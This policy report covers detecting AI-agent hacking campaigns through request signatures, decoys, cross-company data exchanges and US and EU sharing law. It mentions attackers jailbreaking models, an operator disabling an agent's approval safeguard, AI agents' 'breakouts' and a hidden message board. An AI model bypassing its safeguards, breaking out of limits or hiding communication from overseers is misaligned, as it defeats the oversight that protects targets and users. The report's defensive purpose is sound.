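In 2025, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, promoted a method for signing automated requests, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, set up a working group on it. OpenAI began signing requests from its ChatGPT agent that year. The standard was still a draft at the end of 2025, so a missing signature did not indicate bad intent.

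If a provider signs all its customers' requests with one key, a website can use a valid signature to identify the provider but not the customer who sent the request. The provider then has to find the right session from the time of the request and the website's name, unless it attaches a separate identifier to each agent.

### What attackers could do about identifiers

An attacker can leave requests unsigned. The usual reply is that signing still helps defenders, because they can set aside the honest agents that sign and examine the rest.

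Suppose 10,000 agents use a service in a day and 100 of them, or 1 per cent, are attacking it. If 90 per cent of the 9,900 honest agents sign their requests, 990 honest agents and the 100 attackers are left unsigned, so the attackers' share of the remaining group rises to 9 per cent. With a pooled suspicion score, the attack would also stand out about three times as clearly. If only 20 per cent of honest agents sign, the attackers' share rises to just 1.2 per cent.

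The benefit of signing nearly disappears on a website that people also use, because their browsers don't sign requests and attackers can pretend to be people. With 90,000 human visitors, the attackers' share of unidentified visitors rises only from 0.10 to 0.11 per cent, even when 90 per cent of honest agents sign. Signatures are therefore most useful on services meant only for software, where the owner can eventually refuse unsigned requests.

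Signatures could help more directly against stolen access. An ordinary key works for whoever has it, which is why the ARTEX agents could pool the ones they stole. A service could instead accept a key only with the signature of the agent it belongs to. A thief who had only the key could not use it, and trying to would reveal the theft.

That protection fails if the thief also steals the secret signing key or takes control of the agent. The requests then carry the victim's valid signature. Investigators would at least know whom to contact, and the victim's activity log might show when the unfamiliar instructions began.

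Attackers can also register identifiers of their own. The criminals behind a campaign called TamperedChef already do something similar with the certificates that identify a program's publisher. According to Help Net Security, they obtained certificates through a changing set of shell companies registered in the United States, and used a different company to replace a certificate after it was revoked. Attackers would probably abuse agent identifiers in the same way, although setting up companies costs money and leaves records that investigators can compare.

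### When the model runs on the attacker's own machines

In July 2026, investigators found that someone had used an open-source assistant called Hermes to explore the network of Thailand's Ministry of Finance. The operator had installed it on a rented server and switched off the setting that asks for approval before risky commands. According to The Hacker News' *Hacker Runs Hermes AI Agent Unattended for Post-Exploitation at Thai Finance Ministry* (2026), "there was no account to ban." The investigators learned what the agent had done because the operator left its logs on an open web server.

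An agent's software can run locally but call a model over the internet, in which case the model's host could have records. If the model is local too, no model provider has any records, and a company renting out the server may know little beyond who paid for it and how much computing it used.

Even the attacker's files may not reveal which AI provider to ask for usage records. The security company Dream recovered 1,395 files from an attack on a government that the Financial Times identified as Taiwan's. The attackers had run up to eight agents at once for four days. According to Tom's Hardware's *Suspected China-linked hackers used AI*, the researchers could not determine which model powered the agents.

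By contrast, transcripts from a two-week attack on a European telecommunications company showed that the agent used DeepSeek Flash. They also contained a jailbreak of about 78,000 characters, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom*. If the attacker used a hosted copy of the model, the host could search its records for that text to find related sessions. If the attacker ran the model on their own computer, no host would have records to search.

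Outsiders can observe some self-run models. SentinelOne and Censys spent 293 days studying thousands of open-source models that people had left reachable from the internet. According to Newsmax's *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026), the researchers could read the standing instructions of about a quarter of them and judged that 7.5 per cent of those could enable harm. A model on a private machine behind a firewall would not appear in such a survey.

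The target of an attack can record what an agent does, no matter where the model runs. Google says programs such as ARTEX currently favour speed over stealth and leave recognisable traces in traffic and code. It has written detection rules for ARTEX, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite early research on traces left by agents that is consistent with this. But the traces identify the program, not the person using it. Censys eventually counted more than 1,600 exposed ARTEX control panels, so two targets that find the same traces may have been attacked by different people.

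The timing of an attack can suggest that a model is involved. On one MadPot decoy, a visitor carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error. Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* (2026) reports that about a quarter of the actions came within half a second of the previous one, and that the longest pauses, of 30 to 68 seconds, came when the visitor changed strategy. AWS concluded with moderate confidence that the visitor was an autonomous agent, reasoning that a person would have been slower and that a fixed script could not have used unfamiliar tools.

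Such decoys can collect evidence quickly. The median time before attackers reached a new sensor fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026. Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026) reports that AWS also saw attempts to exploit known flaws in popular AI software rise from about 680,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to 6.2 million in the third. Many of those attempts may have come from ordinary scripts.

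Comparing targets can reveal an attack's extent even when nobody has the model's records. In one ARTEX campaign, attackers used stolen application identities to try to sign in to more than 2,250 organisations that used ConnectWise Cloud Backup. A single organisation might have noticed only an unfamiliar sign-in, but Microsoft ran the service they were targeting, so it could compare the attempts across customers. Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026) advises organisations to preserve their Microsoft sign-in and audit records, which would help investigators make the same comparison later.

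Those records can show which identity an attacker used, when and from which address. They generally can't show how many agents took part, what the operator told them or which targets they had yet to try. McCarthy and Ramati (2026) could present both sides of one attack in *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* because they had the operator's leaked logs.

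## Who would pool the records, and what would they share?

Investigators usually need companies to share what they have seen with one another to follow a campaign across several of them, unless the attacker's own logs leak. AI companies already exchange some information about attacks they have found. To find an attack that none of them has noticed, they would have to compare much more of what their customers do, and the plans for that are still proposals.

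### Four levels of sharing

| What a company shares | Example | What it helps others find |
|---|---|---|
| A published report | Anthropic's account of the GTG-1002 espionage campaign | Similar attacks, often months later |
| An indicator, a shareable sign of an attack | A network address or the name of a script | More of the same campaign |
| An alert in a common format | The attackers' models, tools and methods, in fields that software can read | More of the same campaign, and others that use the same methods |
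| Activity, raw or summarised | Every address that used a service today, with a suspicion score | Campaigns that nobody has recognised |

AI companies most often share information through published reports. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists seven such reports by OpenAI between February 2024 and June 2025, about one every three months. Companies also pass on indicators, as Anthropic did with the scripts of a propagandist who used 29 accounts.

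Companies can share reports, indicators and alerts only after somebody has recognised an attack. If four companies each hold a quarter of the evidence and none finds its own quarter suspicious, they have nothing to report. Analysts comparing activity across all four, as DShield's volunteers do with firewall logs, may see the attack before any of the companies does.

Joint analysis isn't always necessary, even when an attack involves several companies. If Hugging Face had shared the network name of OpenAI's package store as an indicator after the July break-in, OpenAI might have recognised its own agents sooner. The levels also overlap, because a company can share an address it only suspects, and several weak suspicions about the same address may together form stronger evidence.

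### A common format for alerts

In May 2026 Mittelsteadt and colleagues proposed an Agent Security Alert Standard, a set of rules for what companies publish when they find agents carrying out an attack. They complain that existing reports often name a product but not the model version, leave out how the attackers bypassed its safeguards, and contain few indicators to search for. Some claims are also hard to check. For example, Anthropic didn't explain how it measured Claude's share of the work in the GTG-1002 campaign, or whether it counted the human effort of developing the attack. Reports tend to come late, and each company decides which partners to warn earlier.

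Under the standard, an alert would begin with the usual contents of a security bulletin, such as the affected systems, the severity and ways to limit the damage. It would also include the exact model, the jailbreak used, the software that coordinated the agents, any other agents they had hijacked, and how much of the attack was automated. Companies would publish each alert in one form for people and another for software, because a person may read the alert too late to stop an agent.

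Mittelsteadt and colleagues would prioritise the indicators that attackers find hardest to change. Network addresses and file fingerprints are easy to change, and often there is no malicious file to fingerprint. They cite CrowdStrike's finding that 79 per cent of the attacks it detected in 2025 involved no malware. Methods stay useful for longer as indicators, because an attacker can't skip a step that the goal requires. Tools may also stay useful, since an agent has a limited number of suitable ones to choose from.

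But the indicators that last longest are often the least specific. Traces of ARTEX, for example, identify the program but not the person using it. An alert about methods therefore helps find similar attacks but is poor for deciding which ones belong to the same campaign.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues acknowledge that even "AI agent" has no settled definition, so the standard would need frequent revision. They also don't know whether companies would adopt it. Attackers' agents might read the alerts and change their methods, and others could learn a jailbreak from a detailed description of it. Stein and colleagues raise the same concern about collecting information on misuse in general.

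The researchers want an industry group to write the first version because that would be faster. They suggest the Agentic AI Foundation, which maintains a common method of connecting agents to tools, or the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies. An established standards body could take over later. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning their own safety standards body and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

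### An exchange for activity

The same researchers also propose an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange (ACE), which would collect signs of agent activity from many companies and search them for campaigns. It would send alerts and could eventually coordinate the response, for example by asking a cloud host to shut down an attacker's machines.

The members would be model providers and cloud hosts from many countries. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want smaller model providers to join too, because an attacker may use a weaker model for part of the work. Cloud hosts could help find attackers who run open-weight models on rented machines. National response teams and industry groups, such as those for banks or hospitals, would not be members, but they would supply indicators and pass on alerts.

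A group with many members would see more, but companies share less with organisations they don't trust. The researchers suggest an inner group of the most important companies, like the one large US financial firms have.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe two ways to collect data. The exchange could put sensors where customers' software connects to each member's models, to look for signs such as one agent directing others or an unusual sequence of tools. Or members could run decoys and pool what those record. Decoys would expose far less about honest customers but would miss any attacker who never visited one. They think that detecting attacks split across companies may require raw activity data in near real time. They also call for research into the minimum data needed, which nobody has yet established.

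The analysts would look for signs such as a user switching between models or a chain of tools that crosses several platforms. That would require working out which actions on different platforms came from the same agent, and which outputs of different models belonged to the same task. Agent identifiers could help with the first problem when agents carry them. The researchers describe both problems as areas of active research, so the plan has a serious gap. Without a reason to group particular records, an exchange would face the same problem as a provider adding up the scores of all its customers, but with more data.

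The exchange also needs money and someone to run it. Mittelsteadt and colleagues lean towards an exchange run by industry and partly funded by one or more governments, with contracts that commit it to protecting the public as well as its members. They consider the United States the most natural sponsor because many of the largest AI and cloud companies are there, but they worry that its cybersecurity funding may be unstable. Membership fees would be steadier but could exclude organisations that need the warnings.

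Foreign companies might also object to an American sponsor because the US government might restrict who receives the exchange's warnings. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes a similar restriction, a US order that required Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models.

The exchange could be a single organisation, a network with a central team, or a set of separate national bodies. A single organisation could best connect the evidence, but a break-in there could expose sensitive records from every member and show attackers what the exchange can detect. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend that Congress commission a detailed plan and that a few companies test the sensors first. They list legal uncertainty, the cost of taking part and companies' fear of losing secrets among the reasons the exchange might fail.

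### One campaign seen by four organisations

Suppose an attacker rents 12 machines from a cloud host and uses them to run agents that attack a hospital group. The agents ask provider A's model to write scripts that test logins, and provider B's model to turn staff lists into likely usernames. Then they try a few passwords from each machine.

| Organisation | What it sees on the first day | What it sends to the exchange that evening | What it sends if it shares only known attacks |
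|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A | Requests for login scripts from 12 addresses | A score for every address that used its models | Nothing |
| Provider B | Requests to sort staff lists from the same addresses | A score for every address that used its models | Nothing |
| Cloud host | Traffic from 12 machines to both providers and the hospital group | A score for every machine's address | Nothing |
| Hospital group | A few failed logins from each address | A score for every address that tried to log in, sent through its industry group | Nothing until it notices the attack, then the 12 addresses |

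Suppose the daily scores of harmless addresses follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the campaign raises the score of each of its addresses by 1.5 at each organisation. An organisation that can tolerate ten false alarms a day among a million harmless addresses has to set its limit at about 4.26, which the attacker's addresses will rarely exceed.

The exchange adds up each address's scores. With four organisations, the campaign raises the total by 4 × 1.5 = 6, while the standard deviation of the total rises to √4 = 2. The campaign therefore stands out by 3 standard deviations instead of 1.5.

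| Organisations that share their scores | Shift in standard deviations | Chance that at least one of the 12 addresses raises an alarm on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 3% |
| 2 | 2.1 | 18% |
| 3 | 2.6 | 44% |
| 4 | 3.0 | 73% |

An organisation working alone would have to add up four days of scores to reach 73 per cent.

After an alarm about one address, the exchange asks all four organisations what they know about it. The cloud host replies that the same customer rents 11 other machines. Providers A and B look up the accounts that used the 12 addresses and read their requests. Nobody could see before this point that the scripts and the user names belong together. The exchange sends the addresses to its other members as indicators, then issues an alert describing the method so that other hospitals can search their own logs.

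Without the daily scores, the first message comes from the hospital group, perhaps after an agent has broken into its systems. The two providers can then find the accounts just as easily, but the attacker may already have the patients' records.

This calculation assumes that the organisations' scores are independent and that the attacker uses the same addresses everywhere. If the attacker reaches each organisation through different addresses, the exchange has no reason to add the weak scores together unless something else links them, such as payment details or timing. Some harmless addresses would also score highly everywhere, for example those of a security company that tests hospitals' defences.

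### Precedents in fraud, child protection and electricity

The Global Signal Exchange, which Google launched in 2024, collects signs of fraud and scams from companies around the world. It served as the model for ACE. Most members pay, but some public bodies, such as national police forces, can use it for free. According to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, it has grown from 40 million signals to more than 700 million, and about 60 per cent of the signals it shares are new to the organisation that receives them.

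Lantern is a programme of the Tech Coalition, an alliance of technology companies that works against the sexual abuse of children online. Since 2023, participating companies have shared signals through it, such as email addresses, user names and web links connected with abuse. A signal doesn't prove that anyone has broken the rules, so each company investigates before acting. The Tech Coalition reported that during the pilot, links shared by the file-hosting company Mega led Meta to remove more than 10,000 profiles, pages and accounts from Facebook and Instagram.

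In the US energy sector's CRISP programme, sensors at electricity companies automatically send records of network traffic to a central team, which looks for threats to the whole sector.

| Programme | What members share | Who may join | Documented result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Signal Exchange | Signs of fraud and scams | Paying organisations and some public bodies | About 60% of shared signals are new to the recipient |
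| Lantern | Signs of child sexual abuse | Technology companies that the Tech Coalition admits | More than 10,000 removals by Meta after one company's tip |
| CRISP | Raw network activity | Electricity companies | Covers about 70% of the North American electricity market |

Only the Lantern figure counts actions companies took as a result. A signal can be new to its recipient without stopping a scam, and CRISP's coverage doesn't show how many attacks it has found.

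CRISP is the only one of the three in which members routinely send records of activity that nobody has flagged. Mittelsteadt and colleagues take its success as a sign that an AI exchange could overcome similar obstacles. But electricity companies often serve separate areas, and they share records of their own networks to protect themselves. AI providers compete for the same customers, and they would be sharing those customers' conversations partly to protect others.

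### What AI companies share now

The Frontier Model Forum runs the main channel for sharing information between AI companies. Its members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) says the agreement covers weaknesses in models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Members may use what they receive only for nine purposes related to safety or security, such as improving their monitoring.

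In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged information, including security weaknesses and collections of jailbreaks. The Forum says this has helped members make their systems safer, but doesn't say how many warnings they exchanged, how quickly, or whether any of the warnings exposed a campaign. It plans to try sharing with AI companies outside the Forum.

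The Forum's work clearly covers some coordinated activity. Ghaffary and Eastland (2026) reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share information about Chinese competitors that copy their models. It is less clear that the Forum's work covers hacking campaigns, because the agreement defines threats as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. An attacker who sends a model only ordinary-looking requests and combines the answers elsewhere may not obviously be doing either.

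Mittelsteadt and colleagues object that the Forum excludes cloud hosts and divides its attention between hacking, biology and policy. The first objection is only partly right, since three of the Forum's members, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, run three of the largest clouds. But smaller hosts and foreign providers are absent, and the Forum's publications don't describe members comparing their customers' activity.

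The US government planned its own channel, an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). An ISAC is a body through which organisations, usually in one industry, warn one another about threats. In July 2025, President Trump's AI Action Plan called for the AI-ISAC to share information about AI security threats among critical industries, Cybersecurity Dive reported. In February 2026, an official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) called the project an "ongoing policy dialogue" and had no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). There has been no public sign of a launch since. A private Florida body, announced in EIN Presswire's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025), also calls itself the AI-ISAC but is a separate organisation.

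By November the White House had an AI task force, but CISA was not part of it. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*, reports that experts worry CISA's absence could hamper the group's work with critical industries. Even if the AI-ISAC opens, Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect that companies would hesitate to share sensitive material such as chat logs with a government-run body, and that a national body would miss much of an international campaign.

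Other US channels cover related problems. CISA (2025) published a guide to voluntarily sharing information about AI security threats. A newer clearinghouse called Gold Eagle collects reports of software flaws that AI models discover, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. It could help a company repair a flaw before agents exploit it, but not find the accounts behind an attack.

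In August 2026 an industry group proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), partly in response to incidents such as OpenAI's. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) invited comments on the draft. Members would report cases where an AI system breaks into someone else's system, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a target after its operator suspects it lacks permission. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) says AI developers, cloud companies, researchers and critical industries could join, while governments could only observe.

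SAFE would also collect near misses. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that these would be the most valuable reports, because an agent that tests a boundary and fails never makes the news. The secret message board that OpenAI's staff saw in May would have been a good candidate for such a report. But members can report only the near misses they notice, so SAFE would not by itself uncover a campaign that looks harmless to every company involved.

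### Why companies might hold back

AI companies have secrets to protect from one another. Stein and colleagues point out that figures on usage by industry or region could show competitors where to find customers. Sending an address and a score reveals less than sending a conversation, but a list of every address that used a service still reveals a good deal about its customers. Google's rivals might also object if an AI exchange ran on Google's cloud, as the Global Signal Exchange does.

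Companies also pay for sharing, while much of the benefit goes to others. Suppose taking part costs a provider $2 million a year and prevents $10 million of damage, of which only $0.5 million would have fallen on the provider. The net gain to everyone combined is $8 million, but the provider loses $1.5 million. It would do better to stay out and rely on warnings from competitors that share.

This may explain why AI companies' clearest example of tracking coordinated activity together involves the copying of their own models. The companies are the victims, so they gain directly from finding the culprits. When agents attack a hospital, the agents' provider may be somewhat embarrassed, but most of the harm falls on the hospital and its patients.

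An exchange could refuse to send warnings to companies that contribute nothing. That might work for large AI providers, but cutting off hospitals and small businesses would conflict with ACE's public purpose. The exchange could instead send warnings to everyone and let only contributors search the pooled records.

Some reports will be wrong, and attackers may send false ones. Mittelsteadt and colleagues mention a case in which attackers fed the web addresses of legitimate security companies into decoys, and other defenders then blocked those companies. Repetition can make such errors look convincing. If one provider wrongly reports an address and three others pass it on, an exchange that doesn't record where each report came from will count four independent reports instead of one. Lantern's rule that each company investigates for itself would catch some of these mistakes, but it also slows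 the response.

Even a correct report can arrive too late. SAFE's draft allows four business days to report an incident to the exchange and 30 days to publish a preliminary report, according to Cybersecurity Dive, but some ARTEX intrusions took less than three hours. AI firms have often been much slower than SAFE would allow. They often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months later, and sometimes only after outside researchers had found them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The recipients also need staff to handle the reports. The Frontier Model Forum warns that an organisation can require reports without being able to act on them.

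Doubts about legal protection add to the delay. The US government has set up a new council where officials and critical industries can discuss threats, but it lacks the liability protection its predecessor offered, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

The absence of some providers is the hardest gap to close. In the hospital example, losing one of the four organisations lowers the chance of detection on the first day from 73 to 44 per cent. Many ARTEX attackers used Chinese models, yet the Forum has no Chinese members, and its members are using it to catch Chinese firms. DeepSeek would have little reason to trust such a group with its records, and the group would have little reason to trust DeepSeek.

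When attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines, there may be no provider to contribute records, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues accept that any exchange would capture little of this activity.

### Why incident reports are not enough

Governments already require some companies to report serious incidents. A 2022 US law requires critical industries to report cyber incidents within 72 hours, although ExecutiveGov reported that the government had postponed the final rules until May 2026. Stein and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act includes duties to monitor certain AI systems after release and to document serious incidents. Csernatoni and Pawlak argue that European rules were written for human operators and static software, and only partly fit agents that act at machine speed.

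More reporting may follow. In November 2026 the White House task force discussed national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents, according to CNA. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, has suggested that interested countries start with an international reporting pilot that includes near misses, according to *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation* in The Independent Singapore.

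The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes these duties from continuous sharing. An incident report goes in one direction, usually from a company to an authority, after an event serious enough to meet a legal definition. Continuous sharing goes in several directions and includes weak signs that may turn out to be nothing. The Forum argues that a duty to report every weak sign would make the important cases harder to find, and that companies will share less if taking part in an exchange can trigger a legal duty to report. The Forum's members benefit from narrow duties, but the first argument is sound because, under the limits in the hospital example, four organisations reporting separately would send the authorities up to 40 false alarms a day.

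On the first day of that attack, none of the four organisations has an incident to report. The hospital group may have one once an agent gets in, and under the US law it would have 72 hours to report it. The cloud host and the two providers might never have one, because each sees only a customer doing ordinary work.

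## Can records be pooled lawfully without exposing ordinary users?

An exchange can find a campaign that no company has recognised only if it has records about people nobody suspects. In the hospital example, each organisation sent a score for every address it had dealt with that day, though only 12 belonged to the attacker. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the records reveal, what the law allows, and how much of the comparison computers can do without showing anyone the records.

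### What prompts and logs reveal

People ask AI models about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and paste in contracts and unpublished work. An agent's log can reveal more than the user typed, because the agent may have opened files and email to do its job. Chan and colleagues expect that as agents take over more of what people do, information about the agents will amount to information about their users. They add that agents may be easier to monitor than people, because much of what agents do passes through the companies that run them.

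Governments or AI companies could use usage records for unjustified surveillance. A few cloud hosts dominate the market, and Chan and colleagues argue that monitoring those hosts' customers would therefore amount to monitoring much of society. Attackers could also steal the records from a host with poor security.

Companies could also reuse the records for purposes their customers never expected. Anthropic linked accounts to Moonshot by matching request metadata to the public profiles of senior employees. An employer or a government could use the same method to identify a whistleblower.

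Another objection is that certified companies could gain power over users. If useful services accept only these companies' agents, users will have to choose one of them, even if it logs too much or its agents work badly in their language. Chan and colleagues also warn that relying more heavily on a few companies could make those companies' failures more damaging.

### When one mistake spreads

Suppose four AI companies each wrongly ban one customer in 1,000, and a million people use all four. If the companies decide separately and their mistakes are unrelated, practically nobody loses all four accounts. If each company automatically copies the others' bans, about 4,000 people lose all four accounts, because a mistake by any one company is enough.

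In practice, companies' mistakes are correlated, since a professional security tester may look suspicious to all of them. But when companies automatically copy each other's decisions, they also harm people whom only one company would have suspected. A university or mobile network may put thousands of people behind one network address, so blocking that address cuts them all off. Someone whose key was stolen and used could also lose access. Lantern's rule that each company investigates before acting would prevent most of this damage.

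Appeals can work only if the exchange records which company made each report and tells every recipient when that company withdraws it. Otherwise a customer might win an appeal at one company and stay banned at others. Companies would probably not explain their evidence in full, because attackers can appeal too and would learn how they were detected.

### Limits on collection and access

Chan and colleagues propose collecting more data about risky activities and less about others. They would give priority to services such as scientific platforms that handle pathogens, and to business use over personal use. They also suggest data trusts, in which users or their representatives decide how others may use the records.

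An investigator may be given totals, records without names, or records that identify people. The investigator may also be allowed to read everything, or only to run approved searches or request particular records with a reason. Chan and colleagues recommend the least access that will serve the purpose, with a third party approving requests to identify someone.

The US regulator of futures markets already identifies people in order to link their accounts. It collects reports identifying traders whose positions exceed a threshold, so that it can add up each trader's holdings across accounts and brokers. These reports leave out small traders. An AI exchange could not easily copy the threshold, because attackers can keep each account's activity as low as an ordinary customer's.

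Deleting records early protects users but also helps patient attackers. Khilar's slower method needed about three weeks to flag even an undisguised campaign, so an exchange that deleted everything after seven days could not use it. As a compromise, an exchange could delete the text of conversations within days and keep weekly scores for several months. A score reveals much less than a conversation, but investigators could no longer check what caused it.

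To enforce purpose limits, the exchange could log every search, and an outside auditor could check whether each one had an approved reason. These audits would probably catch an employee looking up an acquaintance, but they would do less against a government that changes the law to permit new uses. The best protection against that is to hold fewer records.

### The US sharing law and its deadline

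The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 legally protects American companies when they exchange information about cyber threats. In early December 2026 it was in force but due to expire on 11 December, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). The Act had already lapsed twice, during the government shutdown in autumn 2025 and again in early 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

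The House version of the annual defence bill would renew the Act through 2035 and add definitions relating to AI, but the Senate version contains no renewal. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, will support a long renewal only with new limits on the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which he accuses of having threatened free speech (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*).

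On 3 December the Senate's majority leader, John Thune, took the first step towards a vote on a package that might include the defence bill. Its text was still being negotiated, according to Richman (2026), in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*. The stopgap law that funds the government expires on the same day as the Act. On 1 December, IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits* reported no agreement on replacing it.

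A lapse might not stop companies from sharing. According to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026), the lapse in autumn 2025 had limited effect in practice. But industry associations have told Congress that Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws, depends on the Act's protections. They have an interest in keeping those protections, but the effects of a short gap that everyone expects Congress to close are a poor guide to the effects of permanent expiry. Companies would probably be slower to join a new exchange than to leave an old one.

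### What the Act protects

The Act allows companies to share "cyber threat indicators" with one another and with the government. The Congressional Research Service lists protection from antitrust liability among the Act's main provisions. The Act also protects companies from lawsuits over sharing that follows its rules, and other laws, including privacy laws, do not prevent such sharing.

The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024) sets three conditions for sharing. The information must be necessary to describe or identify a threat or weakness, and the company must share it for a cybersecurity purpose. Before sharing, the company must also remove anything it knows to be personal information about a specific individual, unless it is directly related to the threat.

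A company may usually share the address of a deceptive email's sender, but not the recipients' names. It may name the owner of a hijacked account if others cannot detect the attack without the name. By the same reasoning, an AI company could probably name a customer whose stolen key was being used in attacks, but would have to remove the customer's own unrelated prompts.

The condition about personal information is weaker than many privacy rules. It covers only information that the company knows, at the time of sharing, identifies someone, while those rules often also cover information that somebody could link to a person later. The two departments still advise particular care with user-written text, because it is more likely to contain sensitive details.

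The Act was written for indicators, and pooled usage records do not fit it well. The departments say, for example, that a hacked computer's entire hard drive may fall outside the Act, although indicators extracted from the drive are eligible. They apply the same limits to sharing network logs in bulk. The table applies these definitions to records that AI companies might want to share. The guidance does not have the force of law, and a court could disagree with any of the table's answers.

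| What the company wants to share | Does the Act probably cover it? |
|---|---|
| An address that tried stolen passwords | Yes |
| Prompts that an attacker used to plan a break-in | Yes, without unrelated personal details |
| A score for every address that used a service | Mostly no, because nearly all the addresses are harmless |
| Accounts that produce invented political news | Probably not, because they attack no computer system |
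| Accounts that copy a model through its answers | Unclear, because breaking consumer terms of service is not enough by itself |

Sharing outside the Act may still be legal, but the company loses the Act's protection and has to comply with every other law that applies. As a result, activity that nobody has yet flagged, the exchange's most valuable material, has the least protection. Renewing the Act in its present form would not change that.

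### EU data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, which often includes IP addresses. In the Breyer case of 2016, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a visitor's changing IP address is personal data for a website's owner if the owner has legal means to identify the visitor. The Court also accepted that the owner may have a legitimate interest in keeping such addresses to protect the site.

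Under the GDPR, a company can process personal data for a legitimate interest if it needs the data for that purpose and the effect on people's rights doesn't outweigh that interest. Recital 49 recognises network security as such an interest, as long as the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. The NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law, also requires member states to ensure that organisations can voluntarily exchange indicators and attack methods.

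Sharing the address of a machine that has attacked a hospital should pass this test easily. Sending a daily score for every customer is harder to justify, because the company would have to show that a less intrusive method wouldn't work. That would be difficult to prove, since nobody has yet established the minimum data an exchange needs.

Sharing whole conversations is harder still, because they often reveal people's health, religion or political opinions. The GDPR generally forbids processing such data without a specific exception, and a legitimate interest in security isn't one. An AI company that handles conversations for a business customer also normally has to follow that customer's instructions, so the contract may rule out sharing.

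Replacing names with codes helps, but it doesn't always take the data outside the GDPR. In a September 2025 case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, the EU Court of Justice ruled that coded data might not be personal data for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone, but that it remains personal data for the company that holds the key to the codes. An exchange whose members can easily match the codes to their own customers would benefit little from this ruling.

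The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone. Losing access to one chatbot might not count as a serious effect, but losing every AI service a business depends on could. Having a person review each ban would reduce both the legal risk and the number of mistakes. An exchange based in the United States would also need a lawful way to transfer the data out of the EU.

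### Sharing among competitors

Competition law is meant to stop rivals from coordinating prices or dividing up customers, and exchanging information can help them do either. The US sharing Act exempts exchanges of threat indicators from antitrust law, but the exemption does not permit price-fixing, according to a law firm's note, *Congress Authorizes Cybersecurity Information Sharing And Other Cybersecurity Measures*. Section 108(e) of the Act includes boycotts and exchanges of customer lists among the other conduct it does not permit.

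Pooling records could raise competition-law concerns for AI companies. A list of every address that used a service is close to a customer list. If several companies agree to refuse the same customer, that could look like a boycott, especially if the customer is a competing AI company accused of copying their models. Companies can reduce this risk by sharing the evidence and deciding separately whom to ban.

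If the Act expires, sharing technical indicators should still be fairly safe under antitrust law. In 2014, before the Act existed, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

EU competition law has no general exemption for sharing information about threats. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements and coordinated conduct that restrict competition, unless their benefits outweigh the harm and reach consumers. In its 2023 guidelines, the European Commission advises companies to limit what competitors learn, for example by giving the data to an independent third party that returns only combined results. Several of the technical methods for protecting users' privacy would also protect the companies' commercial secrets.

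### Summaries instead of conversations

Tamkin and colleagues (December 2024) describe Clio, Anthropic's system for studying how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. It works in four steps:

1. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out personal details.
2. The system turns the summaries into embeddings and groups similar ones.
3. A model writes a title and description for each group, again without personal details.
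4. The system drops groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information.

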